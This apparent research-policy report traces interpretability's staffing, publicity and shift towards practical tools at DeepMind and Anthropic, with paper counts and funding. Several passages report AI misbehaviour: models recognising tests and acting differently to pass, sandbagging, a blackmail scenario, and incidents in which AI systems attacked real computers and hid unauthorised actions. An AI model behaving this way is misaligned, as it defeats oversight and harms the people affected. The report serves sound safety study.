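The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety research in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Organisations classed under interpretability account for 122 of them, or about a fifth. The three organisations classed under evaluations together have 100, half of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the two classed under control together have 11.

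The figures are rough. The analyst estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then put each organisation in a single category. As a result, all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other safety work, and Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous, even though they include Nanda's team.

The analysis also can't show when people arrived. It gives every organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. A surge of recruits after May 2024 wouldn't be visible, because they would be counted from the year their organisation was founded.

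Founding dates are more useful. Six of the ten interpretability organisations date from 2024, including the start-up Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce, and they make up 40% of the technical safety organisations listed as founded that year. This is consistent with the features paper having convinced founders and investors that the field had a future, but people who start such organisations usually know the research already, and the list doesn't give the month each began. Press coverage may have done more to help founders raise money than to give them the idea. Goodfire later raised $50 million, and Nanda said he remained "baffled" that an interpretability start-up without a product could do so.

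### Too few people to teach the newcomers

More applicants help only if organisations can hire them. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about what they lacked, updating a similar exercise from 2024. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations were extremely selective and preferred recruits who needed little supervision.

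Employers most valued research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge which ones to drop, and found it the hardest quality to teach. For the moment they wanted what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would have a greater need for Connectors, who invent new lines of research, because AI would be doing more of the routine experiments. For governance, employers needed people who had worked in government and understood how officials make policy.

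MATS describes this as a synthesis of impressions and didn't break the answers down by agenda, so it's unclear whether employers shared Nanda's view that interpretability had more than enough applicants. But publicity can't quickly fix the shortage they described, because students drawn in by a striking demonstration need years to become able to supervise others.

AI companies also need people to turn safety research into working products without making the models worse at other things. Being able to do a first interpretability project with a free notebook and a small model doesn't help much with this. The companies want experienced software engineers for the work, and they mostly recruit from their own staff. MATS thought that it couldn't be learnt outside a leading company.

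With places so limited, extra applicants mainly change who gets in. MATS had already described the applicants it narrowly rejected in 2023–24 as "generally quite talented". According to MATS, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. The ratings should have risen if coverage had been attracting much stronger people, but this isn't a very sensitive test, because the number of fellows grew, which would tend to lower the average, and mentors may have raised their standards.

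The benefit could also be yet to appear. Nanda was running a team at Google DeepMind within about four years of entering the field, which is unusually fast. Someone inspired by Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 who progressed as quickly would be running a team in 2028.

### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a harsher view of recruitment. Its author was surprised to learn that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. A friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author wondered how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could think of their work as a great scientific endeavour.

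The essay suggests that interpretability is in a similar position. Researchers may believe they are doing pure safety work while they build tools that help companies find inefficiencies in their models and improve their products. Its example is Hyena, an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism, whose designers tested their ideas on interpretability benchmarks. The author argues that companies have an obvious reason to steer idealists towards this kind of safety work, and that training programmes prepare people for jobs "which come with large salaries and prestige". The author advises newcomers to ask, "Who will cite my work?"

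This combines two claims. The first is that interpretability helps companies build more capable models, a worry safety researchers had already debated in 2023. Hyena is a real example, but one case doesn't show that the effect is large. The second is that this usefulness explains the field's popularity, but the author offers only a plausible motive as evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, disputed the second claim. He doubted that commercial promise had brought mechanistic interpretability much more funding. He guessed that a directly commercial case accounted for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. He based this on personal experience and on what such teams tend to do, but said he wouldn't explain his reasoning there. His reply is therefore also an impression, though he knows many of the people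 involved.

Another commenter thought the real commercial incentive was the training. This person argued that interpretability prepares people to be ordinary machine learning engineers better than any other kind of alignment research, and that a fair number of young researchers choose it partly for that reason. Even sceptics found this likely. Participants were more doubtful of the stronger claim that companies pay for interpretability in order to produce such engineers, although one found it plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Someone else suggested that people who already liked engineering might instead be choosing the kind of safety research that most resembles it.

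The essay's author later wrote that the main claim mostly stood, and acknowledged that commenters had offered other explanations for interpretability's dominance.

A commenter on the discussion page for MATS's report on its winter cohort raised a similar suspicion. The commenter asked whether the best thing a training programme could do was really "serving as an upskilling program for the scaling labs", meaning the leading AI companies.

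Career data can test part of this. MATS reported that of 72 alumni surveyed in 2024, 78% were doing alignment or control research and one (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. Few trainees seem to have used safety research as a quick route into ordinary AI development. However, the survey reached only 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes, and those who had left the field may have been less inclined to answer. It also can't test the essay's central charge, because someone whose interpretability research at a company ends up improving its products would still count among the 78%.

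If salaries were the main attraction, they should also have drawn people to the other kinds of safety research that the same companies hire for. The essay doesn't explain why interpretability in particular attracted so many. Part of the reason is that it is easy to get into and teaches engineering skills.

### Where people go after interpretability

Interpretability's popularity is less of a problem if the people it attracts later move into other safety agendas. Nanda gave the example of Cody Rushing, whom he had supervised at MATS and who was working full time on control at Redwood Research. Nanda thought this was great, and said he sometimes told people to take an opportunity outside interpretability when they weren't especially suited to it. He also thought that people struggling to get into any area of safety might benefit from learning some interpretability first, because it is easy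 to practise and teaches useful technical skills.

The results for his other trainees are patchier. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda reported that seven of his roughly 50 trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and that two led research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. He was advertising for applicants, so he picked successes, and about 40 trainees are unaccounted for. Of the nine he mentioned, more had stayed in interpretability than were known to have left it.

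Even a named case can be hard to classify. Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's fellows, has brought interpretability skills to another agenda while still working on interpretability. He maintained a widely used interpretability software package and then became Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute. According to a MATS profile, he works at the intersection of interpretability, model monitoring and the risk of losing control of models. His team has published research on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging is a problem for behavioural testing, and someone trained to look inside models may have an advantage in studying it.

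MATS reported that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025, across all subjects, stayed in safety or security work. That figure doesn't separate people who stayed in one agenda from people who changed, and no published figure is known to do so. MATS knows which stream each fellow joined and asks alumni about their current jobs, so it could probably count how many interpretability fellows moved to control, evaluations or governance, and how many people moved the other way.

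## How the leading teams changed course while their reputation rose

In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, did worse than one of the simplest tools in the field. The team had already lost confidence in the method when Nanda told 80,000 Hours that July that people expected too much of interpretability. By the end of 2026, neither DeepMind's team nor Anthropic's still treated fully explaining how a model works as its main goal. In the meantime, MIT Technology Review put mechanistic interpretability on its list of breakthroughs, and journalists from California to Beijing wrote about the J-space.

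### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder's features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task that people outside interpretability would also care about. They compared the autoencoders with the usual tool for that task.

The team trained detectors to spot harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download. A harmful message still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak that worked. The training set had 4,046 examples. In some, the team attached jailbreaks to harmful requests or wrapped alarming text in harmless tasks, such as counting the words. It tested the detectors on 3,850 messages from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

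The usual tool is a linear probe, a larger version of the bridge detector in the first section. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar messages. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and they thought a probe limited to a few clear concepts, such as danger or violence, would pick up fewer.

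They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of message | Unfamiliar kinds of message |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases |
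| Between 2 and 50 features | Nearly perfect with enough features | Below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the original activity | About 0.05 lower than on the original activity |

The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The last row suggests this was partly because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information a detector needs. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

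The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. Early on, the team noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless messages responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar flaws from the data before the final test, which also helped the linear probe. They might never have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

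Other results were mostly similar. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled examples, and found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders, even at spotting accidental patterns in data. They called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. But Smith and colleagues also cited an Anthropic study of biological misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage.

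DeepMind's team concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had somewhat over-invested in them, so it made them a lower priority but kept using them. That is a reasonable response to results from one task and several similar findings. The experiment doesn't show that the features are meaningless, and the team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn "harmful intent" or whether the model has no single concept of it.

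Some specialists had known for a while that outsiders overrated the method. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model usually made it predict about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this, partly because of how papers reported the drop in performance.

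Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers delete the activity they are studying, and is 2.4 when they replace that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction avoids 7.6 of the 8.0 points of added error, so a paper can report that it recovers 95%. But the remaining 0.4 may be the difference between a leading model and a far cheaper one. The 79% in Anthropic's 2023 paper was this type of figure.

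### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues announced a bigger change. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they wrote that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. (The newsletter that reported in May 2025 that DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole had been wrong at the time. By December it was close to right.)

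The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. The errors in autoencoders' reconstructions showed no sign of disappearing. Models also tend to compensate when researchers switch off a component, so the experiment doesn't cleanly reveal what the component did. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which was a large model working through a long task, using tools and writing pages of reasoning.

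The researchers also changed course because they thought AGI might be only two to five years away and wanted results that would be useful by then. They saw new opportunities too, because models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as cheating and behaving differently in tests.

Their main example came from Anthropic, which ran its existing tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team then used steering to suppress this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%.

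The researchers used a simple method. They recorded the model's activity on two prompts, one implying that it was being tested and the other that it was talking to a real user. With invented numbers, the readings might be 5, 2, 4 and 3, 2, 1. The difference, 2, 0, 3, is a rough pattern for "this is a test". If the model's activity during the real evaluation is 6, 4, 5, subtracting the pattern leaves 4, 4, 2, and the model continues from those values. A pattern from one pair of prompts worked better than anything the researchers got from autoencoders. The next day, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the field's long effort to understand models almost completely as "basically fucking useless" for this problem.

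The rise from zero to 8% was enough to show that the original tests couldn't be trusted. But 8% may not be Claude's true rate of misbehaviour, because subtracting a pattern can have side effects, and DeepMind's team regarded ruling them out as a core difficulty of such work.

The team wanted every project to have this kind of feedback. Researchers would choose a goal for future models, such as preventing them from acting differently in tests, then find a task on current models that measures progress towards it. They would try the simplest methods first, including just reading the model's written reasoning. They could still follow their curiosity, but aimed to stop after two weeks and look for a task that would show whether they had found anything.

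In hindsight, the team thought it had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores without learning whether the scores mattered. According to Nanda, it eventually learned that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when nobody knows what is happening in a model, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Golden Gate Claude, part of the earlier publicity, demonstrated a use for which simpler tools work better.

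### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

DeepMind's team didn't ask other researchers to stop pursuing full reverse-engineering. It called the approach "one bet among several" and couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time. The team also admitted that practical tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could get a perfect test score and still miss every strategic deception.

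Rare failures are a more basic problem for an approach that depends on observable behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in ten million, a company that tests it on a million conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to solve this problem with mathematics. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to record the structure that a model acquires during training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. If this worked, researchers could estimate the failure rate without having observed a failure.

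Simple probes can't do that, since they need examples of what they are meant to detect. But Winer calls the plan "hoped-for", and it depends on mathematical tools that ARC is still developing. The plan is a good reason for somebody to keep working on the ambitious goal, but it isn't evidence that the goal is close.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a more optimistic case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The standard example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both. He also found that almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to 99–100% without changing the model's size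 or training data. If language models are similar, researchers can study their neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

The essay got a lot of attention. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

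Specialists were less impressed by the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Christopher Potts considered it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's organisation also seeks a deep understanding of models, so his criticism can't be explained by a preference for quick practical work. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

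In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. For detecting harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of simple method that had beaten autoencoders. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. Neurons also have the advantage of needing no extra training.

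### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically concentrated on "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That programme included work on features and circuits. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would also continue basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations.

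Lindsey's first reason was that people doing safety work at the company needed to understand misbehaviour, catch it in training and in use, and predict how training would shape later models.

He also worried that monitoring written reasoning would work less well as models did more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI had reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, looking at a model's internal activity may become the main alternative to reading its written reasoning.

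There were also incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey saw a growing need for forensic investigation and for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". His team had contributed to published investigations of several cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page also lists an October report on unintended actions by Claude in tests and internal use.

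Nanda had foreseen this use in his talk a year earlier. If a company catches a model putting a security flaw into important monitoring code, he said, the model might have been malicious or merely confused, and nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

Public communication has therefore become one of the team's stated purposes, whereas it was at best a minor reason for the research in Nanda's 2022 list. The public could benefit greatly, since an incident report with evidence about causes is more useful than a headline about a scheming machine. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in what the explanation is, because "the model misunderstood its instructions" is better for business than "the model knew it was doing wrong", and outsiders can't examine Claude's internal activity to check. An explanation confirmed by an outside evaluator would deserve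 more trust.

The team still used its older tools. In May 2026 Anthropic published a small study of why features with similar labels can have different effects. Two features both responded to green things, but only one affected Claude's answer about the colour of grass. The other mostly fed into features for web colour codes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to guess which feature in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Information about what the features fed into, together with the words they promoted, improved the score to 0.355. Labelling features by the texts that activate them, which is the usual method, was therefore little better than guessing for this purpose, at least on this small and deliberately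 difficult set.

The team applied the same method to features for desperation in the blackmail scenario. Several of these features looked alike, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail when the researchers amplified it. They were using decomposition to audit the model, which didn't require a complete map of it.

### Turning activity into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, are the clearest example of the newer work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that turns a model's activity into a passage of text anyone can read, instead of breaking it into unnamed features.

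The method uses two further copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a reading and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to work out the original numbers.
3. A training program compares the two sets of numbers and adjusts both copies to make the difference smaller.

In the three-neuron example from the first section, the reading is 7, 5, 3. If the verbalizer writes "a tourist text about a bridge in San Francisco", the reconstructor might produce 6.5, 5, 3, with a squared error of 0.25. If the verbalizer writes "an apology", the reconstructor might produce 1, 0, 2, with a squared error of 36 + 25 + 1 = 62. Training therefore favours the first description. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains for general readers, nobody knows what a reading really means, so the company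 counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or even readable. The verbalizer could add an invented detail such as "on a foggy morning in 1987", and the reconstruction error wouldn't change if the reconstructor had learned to ignore such details. The two copies could also come to use ordinary words with meanings that a human reader wouldn't recognize. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their case studies with other methods. An auditor would also need to check a particular sentence with other methods before relying on it.

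The researchers used the tool in the company's safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them diagnose worrying behaviour and revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Someone who read only the text would have missed these cases. This goes further than the J-space experiment on the blackmail scenario, where Sonnet 4.5 usually wrote its suspicion down.

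Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether the tool helps with a complete investigation. They gave AI agents a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Stephen Casper had found this kind of comparison missing in 2024. The fault was still planted, so a company can't tell from this test how many natural faults the method would miss.

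Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had also led the 2025 study in which simple methods matched sparse autoencoders.

### What the press reported

Public recognition kept growing while the teams changed their aims.

| Date | What the researchers did | Public recognition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders less priority, and Anthropic published its circuit papers | Fortune reported a breakthrough |
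| December 2025 | DeepMind announced its pragmatic approach | |
| January and February 2026 | Anthropic's priorities were shifting, by Lindsey's later account | MIT Technology Review's list of breakthroughs and a profile in The New Yorker |
| May 2026 | Anthropic published natural language autoencoders | |
| July 2026 | Anthropic published the J-space paper | Headlines about Claude's thoughts |
| October 2026 | Cammarata argued that detailed understanding was more feasible than researchers had feared | An interview in MIT Technology Review |
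| December 2026 | Lindsey explained Anthropic's new priorities | |

The breakthrough listing came six weeks after DeepMind's announcement, but the entry didn't mention that one of the teams it named had just changed its goal. The magazine's longer feature that month did quote Nanda's view that the attempt to explain models fully hadn't gone well.

In April 2026, a Machine Herald (2026) article written by a Claude model still quoted the old definition of the field as an attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. An AI-written article is likely to repeat older articles, so it is poor evidence of what journalists knew, but some readers will have got their picture of the field from it.

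Lindsey's update seems to have attracted little coverage in its first days. The one known news report, a Chinese article reposted on Sina on 8 December, described the change accurately and noted that Anthropic hadn't abandoned basic science. It also reported that the company didn't yet consider the monitoring of internal activity reliable enough to be a main line of defence. English-language outlets may have needed more time. The update also lacks most of what attracted journalists to earlier results, since it doesn't feature a model speaking as a bridge or make any claim about consciousness. Anthropic also mentions the change on its team page, where it says that early work mapped models' mechanisms and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models.

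The press had more information to report when the subject was a tool. Even then, blogger Philipp Dubach (2026) complained that Anthropic's press release on natural language autoencoders had left out structural problems with the method, though he accepted that the method works.

### An abandoned aim or a working tool

One reading of these events is that interpretability is famous for a goal its leading teams no longer mainly pursue. The features of 2024 and the circuits of 2025 impressed people as steps towards a complete explanation of models. Dario Amodei's essay had set 2027 as the target for reliably detecting most problems, but in December 2026 his company's researchers didn't trust internal monitoring as a main defence. Readers who expect a complete explanation soon, or a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, are relying on a promise the teams have postponed or dropped.

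The other reading is that the research has become the practical tool that reporters said it might be. The best evidence comes from the audits of two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In both audits, researchers examined the model's internals and found that a safety test was less reassuring than it seemed. Anthropic had admitted in 2024 that it still needed to show that its methods could improve safety, and by 2026 it had made a fair start on showing this.

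The second reading fits the current work better, but it doesn't fully justify the earlier publicity, because most of the tools that proved useful weren't the famous ones. Subtracting a model's internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5's tests. Linear probes, which are older than sparse autoencoders and need less compute, detected harmful requests almost perfectly. The famous research may have helped indirectly, by training people to work with models' internal activity. DeepMind's team considers that skill one of its main advantages and says it transfers well to other safety problems.

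Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months ends in June 2028. If by then internal monitoring has caught serious misbehaviour that behavioural tests and checks of written reasoning missed, the case for the second reading will be much stronger.

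## Whether other safety research gained or lost

As interpretability became famous between 2020 and 2025, other safety agendas grew faster than it did at the leading AI conferences. That counts against the idea that its fame narrowed safety research, at least among people who publish. It is harder to show that the fame helped the other agendas, because ChatGPT's release in the middle of the period gave researchers a separate reason to study safety.

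### From 34 safety papers to 1,282

The figures come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), which examined whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people and found that no safety paper named Black communities in its title or abstract. The study analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or other. A second pass removed papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side note and assigned the rest to particular agendas.

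Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Over the same years, the share of safety papers on interpretability, including a few on monitoring, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Based on these shares, interpretability papers grew about 22-fold, from 19 to about 417, while other safety papers grew about 58-fold, from 15 to about 865.

The percentages that Silva and Oduro give for other groups of agendas imply roughly these counts:

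| Safety agendas | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 | 22-fold |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and testing | 6 | About 770 | About 130-fold |
| Scalable oversight, multi-agent research and governance | 3 | About 90 | About 30-fold |
| Theory | 6 | About 8 | Hardly any |

Interpretability rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Its share of safety papers fell only because research on attacking and constraining models grew even faster. Theory was the only group that didn't keep pace with the conferences' overall growth, as they accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

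### A tiny base and a narrow definition

There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, so relabeling a few of them changes the growth figures a lot. If five more had been labeled as interpretability, interpretability would have grown 17-fold and other safety research 87-fold. With five fewer, the figures would be 30-fold and 43-fold. Other safety research grew faster in both cases, but the 58-fold figure is not precise.

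Mistakes by the language model are a smaller problem. When a second model sorted a sample of the papers, the two models agreed on the group for 85% of them. Errors on that scale could produce a fall of 23 percentage points only if the model made very different mistakes with early papers than with late ones. The models also agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was more than a side note, but much of this agreement could be chance, because most papers pass that check. One of the authors read the 34 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed about this, and agreed with the main model on 29.

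Silva and Oduro's definition of safety matters more. They count research on highly capable systems, as well as interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work, even if the researchers studied a toy model. They count robustness research only if it concerns language models or AI agents, and class similar work on image classifiers as reliability. Much robustness research in 2020 was about image classifiers. If a researcher switched from tricking image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots, their new papers counted as safety. Some of the 58-fold growth is therefore probably people doing similar work on a new kind of model.

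A broader definition of safety research takes in a very different set of papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) included robustness and uncertainty of all kinds. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that this earlier study had classed as safety. Their own method had classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

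The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. Anthropic published its famous interpretability papers on its own website, so the count omits them. It also omits most of the testing that companies and government institutes do.

### When interpretability's share fell

If interpretability's fame had brought people into other agendas, its share of safety papers should have fallen after the famous results. In their text, Silva and Oduro give the share only for 2020 and 2025, but their totals allow a rough check on the years between. They counted 2,182 safety papers over all six years, including 779 on interpretability and monitoring. Subtracting 2020 and 2025 leaves about 343 out of 866, or 40%, so the share must have been 40% or lower in at least one year from 2021 to 2024.

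The totals don't show when interpretability's share fell. Of the 866 papers, 580 came out in 2024. If the share was already 32.5% that year, it must have averaged 54% from 2021 to 2023, so it fell suddenly in 2024. If it was 44% in 2024, it must have averaged only 31% over the previous three years, so it had fallen early and then partly recovered.

Even if there was a sudden drop in 2024, Golden Gate Claude would explain little of it. Researchers submit conference papers months before they appear and start the work earlier still, so most of the 2024 papers must have been under way when Golden Gate Claude was released that May. A few teams may have been reacting to the features paper of October 2023.

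Safety research as a whole grew over the same period, from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and then a little more than doubled in 2025. The publicity of 2024 came too late to explain most of the first increase, but it could have contributed to the second.

### How rarely other agendas looked inside models

Other agendas could also have gained by borrowing interpretability's methods, and the same data allow a rough test of this. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of the safety papers, or about 820, analysed a model's internals. Presumably nearly all the interpretability papers did. If all 779 did, then so did about 41 of the other 1,403 safety papers, or 3%. If one in ten interpretability papers didn't, the figure for the others rises to about 8%.

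Up to 2025, researchers in other areas of AI safety seldom looked inside the models they studied, at least in conference papers. Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed how much behavioural testing can gain from examining a model's internals, but few testers outside the AI companies have the access to do this with a leading model.

### Three agendas under one heading

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), a list of recommendations for keeping the United States ahead in AI. One section is titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

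The government's main reason was military. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a Georgetown University research centre, the plan cites the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. It recommends a programme on all three subjects under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research. The think tank IAPS reported that the plan also calls for including the three subjects in the next national strategy for AI research. One of its researchers, Joe O'Brien, welcomed this but hoped the programme would cover work that companies neglect, such as research on interactions among many AI systems.

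The plan names control and robustness, which officials would have had little reason to do if they had come to equate safety with interpretability. It also has separate sections on evaluating AI systems, responding to AI incidents, biosecurity and enforcing limits on chip exports. This is fairly good evidence that American policy has not narrowed its view of safety to interpretability.

The national plan's mention of control is also some evidence of spillover from interpretability, because control research was tiny and had almost no public profile. Silva and Oduro found two conference papers on it in six years. A subject that small might not have reached a national plan without interpretability beside it. But the officials may have meant something broader by "control" than the safety agenda of that name, and the military would want robust systems even if interpretability were unknown.

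Interpretability's publicity reached people who write about policy. Five days after the plan came out, the American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability first among several "high-stakes gaps" that might need more federal involvement. To explain the problem, the article quoted an Anthropic blog post that describes AI models as a black box. Andreessen Horowitz had argued against regulation by declaring the black box problem solved, but the institute, which favors deregulation, used the problem as a reason for the government to do more.

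It is unclear how much money followed. As Breaking Defense pointed out, the plan isn't an executive order and only recommends actions, so funding would have to come from agencies' budgets or from Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the plan's three recommended actions on interpretability would each probably help security. But in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan wrote that the plan relied on the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, to invest in "trustworthy, interpretable AI" while the administration was "gutting" that agency. If he was right, some university researchers could have lost grants just as their subject got its own heading in a national plan.

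### Goodfire and other people's money

Private investors have funded interpretability. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from a group that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year OpenAI considered buying it for at least $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

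These sums are large for such a small field, but one company's funding rounds don't show that interpretability draws more money than other safety agendas. That comparison would require totals for each agenda, counted in the same way.

Not all of the money invested in interpretability is for safety. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's announcement of its second funding round, describes a platform for designing and monitoring models. The company also reported that it had used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations, had found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model, and was working with the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. If investors who want a share in those products hadn't backed Goodfire, most of their money would probably have gone to another technology company rather than to a governance non-profit.

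Goodfire said that it had hired its team from leading AI companies and top universities, and some of those people could have worked on other safety agendas instead. Few researchers are experienced enough to supervise others, so losing even one or two of them could hurt a small agenda.

Governments have also funded much less famous safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports teams in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists them under a programme called Safeguarded AI. Britain also funds its AI Security Institute, which mostly tests models. Neither agenda has had anything like Golden Gate Claude to advertise it, so safety research can evidently get public money without a famous demonstration.

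### The case for crowding out

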